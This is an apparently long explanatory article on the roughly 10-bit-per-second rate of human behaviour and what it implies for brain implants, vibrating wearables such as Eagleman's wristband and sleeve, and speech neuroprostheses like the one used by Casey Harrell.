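Zheng and Meister estimate a higher rate for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second, because they start from eye movements. The eyes rest on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters each time. That is 336 to 540 words per minute, considerably faster than most people read non-fiction.

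A much higher figure, about 39 bits per second, is cited for speech. It comes from a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues, who analysed 17 languages by the syllable. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), explains the calculation. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, which is equivalent to picking one of 32 to 256 equally likely possibilities. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables say more of them per second, so the information rate is nearly the same across languages.

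The syllable count is higher because it doesn't account for most of what listeners can infer from context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) estimated how much context helps by running recorded English conversations through a language model. The model predicted each word from up to 128 preceding tokens (words or parts of words), which cover more than half a minute of speech. The word "protein" carries many bits by itself because it is rare, but it carries far fewer after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". On average, a word carried 4.04 bits, and people talked at 13.2 bits per second.

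This is close to the 13 in the table, though Bergey and DeDeo did not assume one bit per character. The true rate is lower if people predict each other better than the model does, and it may be higher if listeners' attention wanders. They also stress that 13 bits per second is an average for casual conversation, not a limit on what speech can convey.

Comparisons between speech and typing depend on the method used to measure them. Comparing 39 bits per second for speech with 10 for typing makes speech look four times as fast, but those numbers come from different methods. When the same method is used for both, clear narration is only a third faster than typing. Neither number includes tone of voice, emotion or the speaker's identity, which can change what a sentence means.

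### The case that people run at about 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister believe that the typist's 10 bits per second is typical of human behaviour. Because that rate might only reflect how slowly fingers move, they looked for tasks in which taking in information is separate from acting on it.

Zheng and Meister's best example is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor inspects the cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder, who finished in 12.78 seconds, inspected the cube for about 5.5 of them and so took in 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between inspecting and solving. Zheng and Meister argue that solving would take far longer than inspecting if the hands were the main obstacle.

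Memory contests give similar figures. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 226 bits, or 17.7 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is 4.9 bits per second. In classic laboratory experiments, people moving their arms quickly between targets reached 10 to 12 bits per second. Top Tetris players manage about 7.

Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their table runs from about 5 bits per second, for pressing the right key when a lamp lights up, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects over half a second. It also includes 39 for speech, which they acknowledge is too high. They regard many of their estimates as accurate only to within a factor of two.

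The estimate for the senses starts with the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The total for the senses is rounded to a billion bits per second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

The size of that gap depends on where it is measured. The retina compresses the signal before sending it on, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Even at the lower figure, a million times more information leaves the eye than appears in behaviour. But this compares what receptors or nerve fibres can carry with what a person uses for a task, much like the comparison between the N1's 200 million bits and Arbaugh's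 9.51. It does not mean that the rest of the signal is useless.

Zheng and Meister apply their argument to Musk under the heading "The Musk illusion". People feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can say because they could have any one of about a thousand thoughts at any moment, but they can have only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he "could just use a telephone". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, went further in Scientific American, saying that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

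### Movement without deliberation

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister count only part of what the nervous system does. In their published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, they accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

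Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mostly as a way of learning. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems rewired to match. The kittens saw orientations spanning only about 40 degrees instead of 180, so adapting fully required log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain unconsciously stores everything the eyes receive. It does not answer Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, because a person who trips has to use new information immediately, whether or not the brain stores it.

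How useful fast signals are depends on what the interface is for. A robotic leg could use fast signals about balance to keep its wearer upright. The same signals would be much less useful to an AI agent waiting for instructions, because they do not convey a decision about what the agent should do.

### Why implant makers still want high data rates

Angle accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second. Angle's company, Paradromics, has a commercial interest in rejecting the conclusion that implants are unnecessary, but Angle still concedes a lot. Angle writes that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything the person wants to do through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959, and that if experience did not matter, existing cortical implants would already be fast enough for people to abandon their bodies and control robots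 through a chat window.

Angle argues for faster devices because experience matters. Zheng and Meister propose that a computer describe the scene to a blind person in words, and that most paralysed people direct a robotic exoskeleton with short voice commands. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful than an implant that produces 100 phosphenes, but says a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. Angle adds that someone who wants to move an arm may not want an AI to move it for them.

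Angle illustrates this with an invented fairground game. The player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog does. Each choice counts as one bit by Zheng and Meister's method. A paralysed player could complete the task by saying "left" or "right" and having a robot throw the ball, but that would take away the fun.

The company also offers a number. The body has 14 major joints or groups of joints. If each can be in 10 positions and a computer checks them 10 times per second, describing the body's posture takes

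14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* treats 465 bits per second as what motor control requires, and concludes that people could not manage simple daily tasks at 10 bits per second. The calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others, a mistake that Zheng and Meister warn against for typing. An elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, and joints move together. Accounting for this would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot, and measuring each joint more finely would raise it, so 465 is not a measurement of what motor control requires.

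Even so, Angle is right that a device may need to carry far more than 10 bits per second. A blind person who wants to see faces needs a detailed picture, even if they remember little of it. This supports high-capacity implants for restoring sight and movement, but not Musk's argument that people need electrodes to give instructions to an AI faster.

### Jiang's case for diminishing returns

Jiang uses the distinction between capacity and usable rate to question the common assumption that expression will speed up in step with the hardware, which Jiang calls the "BCI I/O myth" (I/O stands for input/output). More electrodes should help a lot at first, by getting around damaged nerves, sparing the user the work of moving and reducing the decoder's errors. After that, progress would increasingly depend on how quickly the person can form something worth expressing and, for decoded language, confirm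 that they meant it.

Jiang's main argument is that the extra signals would contain details of how a person carries out a decision. A Rubik's cube solver carries out a single decision about which face to turn by positioning the fingers, steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting the movement by touch. Recording more of this activity would help a computer recognise the decision sooner and more reliably, but the solver would not make more decisions.

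Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot because the listener already knows the situation and the speaker only has to update that knowledge. This suggests that people could also get more done at the same bit rate by instructing an AI that already knows their situation. "Book the usual hotel" is 20 characters long and carries about 20 bits, but an agent that knows its owner's habits could spend an hour acting on it.

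Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their rhythms have hardly changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that this may be because the brain has to keep time with muscles, whose basic proteins differ little between mammals. A stream of intentions thousands of times faster than movement would therefore be unlike anything brains evolved to produce. This argument is suggestive at best, because a rhythm's frequency does not determine how much information each cycle can carry.

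Jiang doubts that brain stimulation could install a skill. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else would not enable them to play, though better feedback might speed up their practice. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write in facts or abstract ideas, which is mostly what an AI would have to send.

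Jiang's argument is entirely theoretical. It presents diminishing returns as likely, but includes no measured curve of usable rate against number of electrodes. Better hardware may still be needed. Like Angle, Jiang points out that reliably recovering even a slow stream of decisions may require vastly more raw data than the decisions contain.

### How far the 10-bit figure reaches

Zheng and Meister's number measures how fast people make deliberate, distinguishable choices with the bodies they have, in tasks that someone can score. The evidence for this rate is good. The tasks use different senses and muscles, and even Sauerbrei, a critic, accepts the result.

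These measurements do not prove a ceiling for every possible interface. Jiang notes that they all come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. Even the memory champions eventually have to show what they remember. Similar rates for eyes, hands and voice suggest a shared limit inside the brain, but nobody knows what causes it. Zheng and Meister find existing explanations unconvincing and cannot say why people don't pursue many lines of thought at once.

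Researchers could test whether a faster stream is possible by asking people with implants to express messages of their own choosing and scoring those messages by the same method as speech. They could also check whether the rate keeps rising with more electrodes and practice. A result of 30 or 40 bits per second would show that people's present bodies limit how fast they can express themselves, but a megabit per second would still be about 25,000 times faster.

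Bits are also a poor guide to how much a choice matters. When an AI agent asks its owner to approve a payment, the owner's answer conveys one bit if yes and no are equally likely, whether the payment is for a taxi or a house.

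## The argument that the brain can learn any channel it needs

Eagleman's case for wearables rests on a general claim about brains, which is that they can learn to use almost any stream of data, whichever way it comes in. He made the case in two podcast interviews in 2020, Mindscape's *David Eagleman on Tapping Into the Livewired Brain* and FUTURES Podcast's *Rewiring the Brain w/ David Eagleman*. Step by step, it goes like this:

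1. All the senses reach the brain in the same form, as spikes.
2. The brain learns to use any stream of spikes that varies in step with actions, rewards or the other senses.
3. The skin and other senses have room to carry new streams.
4. Healthy people will not accept brain surgery for the sake of convenience.
5. Therefore, sending new information to a healthy person does not require an implant.

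The conclusion applies only to getting information into the brain. Eagleman said on the Mindscape podcast that he had bet entirely on cheap, non-invasive ways of doing this, but that "getting it out is the hard part". He said researchers do not understand the brain's spiking code, or even know which neurons they would have to record from to get a good picture.

He also accepts that wearables cannot replace medical implants. On the FUTURES Podcast he said that "for anything very specific" a device has to get into the brain, and gave Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and depression that resists other treatment as examples. These conditions involve faulty brain circuits, and a wristband that vibrates to give its wearer new information cannot change how those circuits fire.

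Eagleman has a commercial interest in the argument through Neosensory. According to his website, the company grew out of his laboratory's vibrating vest, which attracted venture capital.

### Spikes as a common currency

Nobody disputes that the eye, ear and skin turn light, sound and pressure into spikes. In Stanford eCorner's *A Brainy Approach to Innovation [Entire Talk]* (2017), Eagleman drew a larger conclusion from this, describing the senses as plug-in devices for a general-purpose computer. He said that even a professional could not look at a small piece of active cortex and tell whether it dealt with sight, sound, touch or smell.

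Experiments on newborn ferrets support this picture. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eye to a relay station that normally passes sound on to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. The animals could also tell lights from sounds using mainly the rerouted pathway. They largely lost the ability to detect light this way after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

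Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but interpret them more narrowly. Detecting a light is a simple task, and the tests did not show that the ferrets could use their auditory cortex to judge the angle of a line. The areas that first process sight and sound also have a similar basic layout, so the auditory cortex may have processed visual signals much as it processes sounds. It is unclear whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. The experimenters also had to operate on the ferrets on their first day of life, whereas people using a wristband to communicate with an AI would be much older.

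A common format does not imply equal capacity. The wrist and the eye both send spikes, but the wrist has far fewer receptors, so it picks up less detail. The common format is also no reason to prefer the skin to the cortex. In one of Eagleman's own examples, a rat learned to use signals from an infrared detector connected directly to its cortex.

### How far learning can go

Eagleman thinks the brain makes sense of a new signal by learning what it coincides with. For example, a deaf person wearing the wristband sees a dog's mouth move and feels a buzz at the same moment. On the first day, the wearer has to work out that the buzz means a bark. After weeks or months, Eagleman says, they hear the bark and look around for the dog.

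Being able to control the source of the signal helps people learn a new channel. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) reports that Bach-y-Rita's blind volunteers did better once they could aim the camera themselves. People can also learn to use a virtual third arm in about three minutes, moving it by tilting a pair of hand controllers.

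These are good examples of people learning unfamiliar signals and controls, but "any stream" is a much stronger claim. Eagleman supports it by comparing the cortex to contested territory. He says that when someone goes blind, touch and hearing take over the visual cortex, much as the British and Spanish took over land in America when the French sent too few ships.

Makin and Krakauer reject this picture. They say an area of cortex has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a new kind of computation, and affects behaviour as a result. They argue that the classic cases do not meet this standard, and conclude that reorganisation in this sense does not exist. Instead, they argue, experience and injury strengthen inputs and abilities that were already there.

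In one of these cases, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. Afterwards, most of the neurons they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens saw very poorly with the other. Textbooks often present this as one eye taking over the other's territory, although many of these neurons already respond to both eyes in a normal kitten. The open eye's existing connections to them could therefore become stronger, and it did not need new ones.

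Makin and Krakauer give a similar account of blindness. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled their reading errors. These errors may have had more to do with language, though they seem to show that the visual cortex has taken up touch. Later work found that such pulses also interfere with blind people's processing of word meanings. In the braille experiment, the pulses did more harm at the back of the head than over the part of the cortex that handles touch for the reading hand, which would be odd if they were disrupting touch. Most of the unusual activity is in higher visual areas, some of which appear to respond to touch in sighted people too.

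Eagleman often mentions how fast the change happens. Within about an hour of a sighted person putting on a blindfold, their visual cortex starts to respond to touch and sound. New long-range connections could hardly grow in an hour, so the speed fits better with Makin and Krakauer's view that the connections were already there.

This is compatible with adults learning new signals. A braille reader can read, whichever part of the brain is responsible. Makin and Krakauer also chose their cases to support their argument, and set a demanding standard for what counts as reorganisation. But if learning mostly strengthens existing abilities, people should find a new signal easiest to learn when it feeds into an ability they already have.

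Eagleman's own results fit this prediction. His laboratory connected the vest to laser sensors that tracked people and obstacles in an office. A blind participant could feel where the people and obstacles were and found his way around without any practice. This was an unpublished test with one person, but it makes sense that a buzz on the left needs little explanation when it means something is on the left. Eagleman said in 2017 that learning to recognise spoken words through the vest took about a month.

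### Learning a signal as learning to read

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, also think that new channels depend on old abilities. They compare using a sensory substitution device to reading. A child who learns to read usually understands speech already, and learns to recognise the same words by sight. Similarly, someone who learns to recognise a cup from vibrations usually knows what a cup is already.

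The comparison helps to explain how training carries over. Users recognise a new object faster if it belongs to the same category as the objects they practised with, which suggests that they draw on what they know about objects as well as on the raw signal. The comparison also explains why many users do best when someone teaches them the code and they then practise it, as children do with letters. Deroy and Auvray think it works best for arbitrary codes, such as those that turn camera images into sound. Shapes pressed on the skin need less teaching, because people already connect the look of a shape with its feel.

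Deroy and Auvray are less optimistic than Eagleman about how good such devices can become. Trained users are slower and less accurate than people using an ordinary sense, and they need more effort. Sighted people can keep track of several moving objects at once, but no study had shown device users doing so. Many researchers expect better hardware and more training to close the gap, but Deroy and Auvray suspect that part of it is permanent because users also have to learn a translation code.

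They also doubt that users come to see or hear through their skin in any full sense. One much-quoted report that the vibrations no longer felt as if they were on the back came from a philosophy student, who was not a naive participant. Eagleman and Perrotta quote a deaf man who said, after six months with the wristband, that he perceived the sound in his head, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify such a report. Whether users truly see or hear may not matter for messages from an AI, as long as they understand them quickly.

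Eagleman also makes a comparison with reading. He points out that letters are squiggles to anyone who hasn't learned them, but a practised reader grasps their meaning easily. Reading is an encouraging precedent because people take in this learned code faster than speech, which most of them learned first. But readers get years of practice, and they use their eyes, which pick up far more detail than the skin does.

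### A redundant signal teaches little

Eagleman can hear, and he says that wearing the wristband has not changed his brain much. He attributes this to blocking, an effect in which a person learns little from a signal if another signal already provides the same information. Brains change in response to surprise, he explains, and he has already heard the sounds. The same vibrations give a deaf person new information.

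Blocking makes it harder to apply the results from deaf and blind users to healthy people who want to be closer to an AI. A healthy user can already read the AI's message on a screen or hear it in an earpiece. If the wristband only repeats the message, the user has little reason to learn the vibrations.

It also complicates the training, because a beginner who can read a pattern's meaning in a caption doesn't need the pattern. The captions could gradually fade, as the visual signal did in Dadarlat's monkey experiment.

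Age also limits what the brain can learn. Eagleman said it was probably too late for a new sense to help someone who had missed the early years in which children learn language, whatever data came in through the wrist. He also says that people hardly learn a Chinese word they do not care about, because the brain chemistry that makes learning last is missing. So by his own account, the brain can learn "any stream" only if it matters to the person, tells them something new and does not arrive too late in life.

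### Room to spare on the skin

Eagleman and Perrotta call the skin a "high-bandwidth, mostly unused information channel". It does seem mostly unused, since people spend much of the day looking and listening and rarely need their back or forearm for anything detailed. Its high bandwidth is more doubtful. In the same article, they write that giving the skin as much detail as the cochlea picks up would take several thousand motors, too many to fit on a person. The wristband needs only a few because it compresses the sound first.

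The vest, which Novich and Eagleman described in 2015, had the same problem. In tests on the lower back, motors had to be at least 6 cm apart before people could reliably feel two patterns as separate. In a grid with motors only 2.5 cm apart, people did poorly at identifying patterns that differed only in location. They did much better when the vibrations also changed in intensity or swept across the skin. Sweeps help compensate for the skin's poor resolution, but each one takes time, which limits how many messages the skin can receive per minute.

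Bach-y-Rita's chair had already reached this limit. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* reports that the skin of the back could not handle the resolution of the vibrating image, and that the amount of data in outdoor scenes easily overloaded users. His later device, the BrainPort, used the tongue, which has densely spaced touch receptors. Even so, users' acuity was about 20/800, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can see from 800 feet.

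Nobody knows how many new streams a person could handle at once. Eagleman suspected in 2017 that people could add a seventh, eighth and ninth sense without their sight or hearing getting worse, but said the limits were unknown.

### What people have learned through their skin

In *Deciphering Sounds Through Patterns of Vibration on the Skin*, Perrotta, Asgeirsdottir and Eagleman (2021) tested the wristband on deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Participants felt the vibrations for an everyday sound, such as a doorbell, and chose which of three sounds it was. The computer drew the three options from a list of fourteen. The best participants were right up to 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is useful for noticing a doorbell, but picking one of three sounds conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is far less than following a sentence requires.

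Words are harder. In one test of the vest, seven people spent 12 days learning to recognise 100 words and got between 35% and 65% right afterwards. The vest turned the sound of each word directly into vibrations, with low frequencies in one place and high frequencies in another.

The phoneme code whose best learners scored above 90% on 100 words produced a better result. It runs on a forearm sleeve with 24 small vibrators in four rows of six. In *A comparative study of phoneme and word based learning of English words*, twelve participants learned the phonemes first and another twelve started with whole words. Both methods worked, but starting with phonemes gave more consistent results across participants.

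In later training, the best learners reached 500 words in up to eight hours, or about one new word per minute. They typed the words they felt without seeing a list, so they could not pick the nearest option. With an older device that turned the sound of speech into vibrations on the forearm, the only participant learned three or four words an hour.

| Task | Participants | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
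| Vest: 100 spoken words | 7 | 12 days | 35–65% correct |
| Sleeve: 100 words | 24 | 100 minutes | Best learners above 90% |
| Sleeve: up to 500 words | 51, over three studies | Up to 8 hours | Best learners gained about one word per minute |
| Sleeve: four-phoneme words | 3 | Not comparable | 87% on practised words, 77% on new ones |
| Sleeve: two-way messages | 2 | 13 hours over 45 days | 73% of messages correct |

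The score on new words is the most important for communicating with an AI, because it shows that users can understand words they have never felt before. Phonemes make this possible by letting users draw on their knowledge of spoken English, much as Deroy and Auvray would predict. The comparison with the vest is not entirely fair, because the vest has to process real sound, while the sleeve starts from a clean list of phonemes. Starting from phonemes is no drawback for an AI, since its messages begin as text.

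Researchers also measure these devices in different ways. Tan, Reed and Durlach (2009) mention task completion time and detection thresholds as widely used measures, but neither shows how much information gets through. *Methodology for Maximizing Information Transmission of Haptic Devices*, a survey of studies that did estimate this, concluded that valid methods needed to be more widely known.

Recent work has improved the hardware and the codes. *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception*, published in November 2025, explains that compact motors used to be too weak and too limited in frequency to convey much detail about sound, and that newer designs are better. It also notes that vibrations on the wrists have helped cochlear implant users understand speech in noise, but that nobody had yet developed a haptic hearing aid, one that works through touch, with proven benefits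 in everyday use.

### Braille, Tadoma and the speed of reading

People have used touch for language far longer than these devices have existed. Blind readers average 7.5 braille characters per second, according to a figure Makin and Krakauer cite. At five characters per word, that is

7.5 × 60 / 5 = 90 words per minute.

The true figure may be somewhat higher for readers who use contractions, in which one character stands for several letters.

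Tadoma, a method from the 1930s, lets deafblind people follow speech by touching the speaker's face. The thumb rests on the lips while the fingers spread over the cheek and neck, so the hand can feel the lips move, the vocal cords vibrate and air leave the nose. Thousands of deaf and blind children learned it, and some came to understand language almost as well as hearing people, according to a 1945 account. Despite decades of research, no artificial device has matched natural methods like this one. Tadoma shows that touch can carry conversation, but its users cannot receive words faster than the speaker produces them.

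Early studies of the sleeve presented words at about 40 per minute. Shortening the pauses between phonemes and between words is one way to raise that speed. In *Identification of Words and Phrases Through a Phonemic-Based Haptic Display*, Reed, Tan and colleagues (2021) examined how these pauses affect understanding. Users of a similar device understood 65% of the words in unfamiliar phrases when they controlled the pauses, and at most 59% when the pauses were fixed.

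| Channel | Words per minute | Time for a 500-word report |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemic sleeve | 40 | 12.5 minutes |
| Braille | 90 | 5.6 minutes |
| Listening to clear narration | 160 | 3.1 minutes |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 2.1 minutes |

The sleeve's figure measures how fast it presents words. Conversation is much slower, and the pair who exchanged messages sent only about one a minute. Even at 40 words per minute, "The agent needs your approval" would take 7.5 seconds on the sleeve, compared with a little over one second on a screen. A single practised buzz could be as fast as the screen, but only for a message the user and the AI had agreed on beforehand.

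On present evidence, a person who can see or hear would take in language more slowly through the skin than by reading or listening. Braille and Tadoma are very valuable to people who have no faster way to receive it.

### Why more input would not mean faster understanding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that people do not need a cable in the brain to use the internet. The eyes already send the brain around 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to finding meaning in them. Sending the brain more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts that make sense of it also improved.

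Eagleman made much the same point on Mindscape. The host, Sean Carroll, asked whether people might someday read Wikipedia without touching anything, using only their minds. Eagleman replied that the eyes already do this, in a sense, and doubted that anyone needed much more.

The speed of reading supports them. A page puts hundreds of words in front of the eyes at once, and software can flash words one after another far faster than 238 per minute. But people understand less when the words come too fast, even though their eyes can still pick them up. Comprehension therefore limits reading speed, which is also consistent with the slow pace of deliberate behaviour, about 10 bits per second.

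If the purpose is to take in more language, Bostrom's argument is as strong against wristbands as against electrodes. It is weaker for people who cannot see, because their problem is a missing input. It also depends on the eyes being free to read.

### Surgery for convenience

Eagleman said on the Mindscape podcast that nobody would have open-head surgery just to text faster. On the FUTURES Podcast, he said surgeons would also refuse, because patients risk infection and death. A cochlear implant costs around $100,000, whereas a vibrating wristband costs a few hundred dollars.

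This is a forecast about what people will want, and Eagleman did not cite a survey. People already have laser eye surgery and cosmetic operations that they do not need for their health, so some accept surgery for convenience. Their choice depends on the risk and on how much they expect to gain. Neuralink hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030, which would be an early test, and safer operations could change many people's minds.

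For input, however, the expected gain is small. An implant would have to offer a healthy person who can read some benefit that a screen cannot, and faster text is unlikely to be one. Eagleman's conclusion that input needs no implant therefore holds up fairly well for messages and documents. This is mainly because people already have good eyes and ears, and has little to do with the skin's ability to learn new codes.

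Eagleman expects people to use direct links to the brain eventually. He suspects that swallowed nanorobots, which would settle in neurons and send out signals, may one day provide these links without opening the skull. In 2017 he thought that even a capsule of them was almost a decade away, and that showing they were safe would take much longer.

### Where a new channel could still help

Touch has an advantage for signals that someone wants all the time but does not want to look at. The best example in healthy people is feelSpace, a belt developed at Osnabrück University. It has a ring of motors, and the one facing north vibrates. At first wearers feel only the vibration, but over several weeks many come to experience it as a sense of direction.

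One wearer of the belt had to concentrate for the first two weeks, then found it intuitive. Another could recall how places in a city lay in relation to each other without having paid attention to this at the time. Some kept a better sense of direction for a while after taking the belt off. Much of this evidence is wearers' own descriptions, but the belt meets the requirements of Eagleman's argument because it provides something people cannot otherwise sense reliably, and the signal changes as soon as they turn.

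The evidence is strongest for balance. One device uses electrodes on the tongue to signal head tilt, with the tingling moving toward the tip when the user leans forward. Eagleman and Perrotta cite a systematic review of nine randomised trials that found sensory substitution improved balance in patients with neurological conditions. These patients had lost information they needed, so the results do not show that healthy people would gain as much.

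Other background signals are mostly ideas or pilots. Eagleman and Perrotta suggest that people with diabetes could feel their blood sugar, and their laboratory is testing a wristband that lets doctors feel a patient's vital signs. Eagleman has talked since 2017 about feeling stock-market data through the vest, but the 2023 article reports no trial of it. An AI agent could send its owner a faint pulse that changes when the agent gets stuck or becomes less certain, so the owner would not have to keep checking a screen. This is closer to the belt than to the sleeve, because the wearer would follow one changing quantity rather than decode sentences.

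A wearable can also supply information that another sense misses. *Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss* describes a Neosensory wristband that detects particular phonemes and vibrates a different motor for each one. Four motors are enough because the wearer still listens mostly by ear. Blocking should be less of a problem because the vibrations provide information the ears have missed.

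Pilots have a different reason to use touch, since they may have to watch dozens of instruments while listening to the radio. NATO has published a report on touch displays that help pilots navigate in poor visibility, and Fellah and Guiatni built a touch display in 2019 that conveys turn rate, climb angle and warnings. Eagleman and Perrotta present these as promising applications but give no figures for how much better the pilots flew. Touch is attractive mainly because it is usually not already in use, and they leave open whether it is the best channel for new data, because sight and hearing have higher resolution.

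Eagleman's example of fast control is a drone pilot who would feel the aircraft's orientation and heading on the skin, and so could fly it in fog or darkness. He gave no data for this in 2020. The idea is plausible because the pilot would need only a few numbers and would feel the effect of each movement almost at once. Dadarlat's monkeys used an unfamiliar signal in the cortex to correct their reaches in mid-movement, which also suggests that a learned signal can be quick enough to guide action. Only a trial with pilots could settle whether feeling the data on the skin works better than reading a good instrument display.

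## Whether implants get information out faster than hands and voice

Musk argues for electrodes because he thinks fingers and tongues are too slow for output. If the body causes the delay, electrodes should remove it by picking up a thought before it reaches the muscles, and recording from more neurons should speed people up further. Jiang notes that Facebook had a similar goal, announcing a plan in 2017 for high-speed typing "directly from the brain".

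For people with severe paralysis, the body does cause the delay. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, could type 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and communicate 6.8 through interpreters who had learned to understand his remaining speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that a speech implant raised his rate to an average of 56 words per minute.

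A healthy person can already talk at about 160 words per minute. An implant would be faster for them only if thoughts worth expressing come to them faster than they can say them, and electrodes can read those thoughts at that higher speed. Work on the most successful implants hasn't tested either condition, because these implants record the commands that the brain sends to the muscles.

### From attempted speech to text

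In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed four 64-electrode grids in the part of Harrell's motor cortex that controls speech and ran wires from them to sockets fixed to his skull.

To use it, Harrell tries to say a sentence. His muscles cannot produce clear words, but the neurons that control those muscles still fire. For each electrode, a computer counts the spikes and measures the signal's strength at the frequencies where spikes occur. This produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

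Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest numbers into probabilities for the 39 phonemes of American English and for silence. The network learned this partly from sentences that Harrell tried to say as he read them from a screen. The researchers knew which sentence he was trying to say but not when he reached each phoneme, so they used a training method that infers the timing.

A language model then looks for the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. In outline, it looks for the word sequence *W* with the highest value of

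*P*(*x* | *W*) × *P*(*W*),

where *x* is the recorded activity. The first term measures how well the activity fits the words, and the second how likely the words are in English. Suppose the activity fits "please look the hotel" slightly better than "please book the hotel", by 5 to 3. If the language model rates the second sentence as 50 times more likely, that sentence wins by 30 to 1.

Words appear on the screen while Harrell is still trying to say the sentence. When he stops, the system goes over the whole sentence again, and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences. With the newest decoder, this typically takes about 1.2 seconds for sentences of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones. Harrell can then correct the text and have a synthetic version of his old voice read it aloud.

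Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have also built a decoder that turns brain activity directly into a voice, without producing text first. According to Neurotech Reports, it had no detectable delay, and a man with ALS used it to change his intonation and sing simple melodies. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell lists an accurate version for everyday use among the three improvements he most wants, along with making the system portable and wireless.

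All of these steps depend on the user attempting the words. Harrell first tried to speak aloud, at about 30 words per minute. He later switched to moving his face silently, which took less effort, and his speed rose to more than 50 words per minute with the same electrodes. The *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the study explains that he can physically attempt speech faster this way, at some cost in accuracy. When he repeated sentences from a screen, accuracy was above 99% at 30.6 words per minute aloud and 96.5% at 49.7 words per minute silently. His speed therefore still depended on how quickly he could attempt speech, even though the implant bypassed his muscles.

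### Speech implants since 2021

The first decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and offered only 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use*. With two much faster systems in 2023, a woman with ALS reached 62 words per minute and a woman paralysed by a stroke reached 78, but both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, adds that the error rate for the woman with ALS was only 9.1% when the decoder chose from 50 words. Large vocabularies are harder to decode because more words resemble each other.

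*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reported Harrell's first results. On the second day of use, his decoder recognised his words with 90.2% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000, and more training data raised this to 97.5%. He averaged 32 words per minute over 248 hours of conversation, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*.

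Neuralink announced its first speech results on 28 October 2026. One participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% on a 125,000-word vocabulary. The study's leader, Nader Pouratian, also presented the data at a meeting of ALS researchers, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Participant | Year | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
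|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with ALS | 2023 | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| Woman paralysed by a stroke | 2023 | 78 | 1,024 | About 25% |
| Harrell, repeating sentences silently | 2026 | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
| Harrell, repeating sentences aloud | 2026 | 31 | 125,000 | Under 1% |
| Neuralink's participant | 2026 | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |

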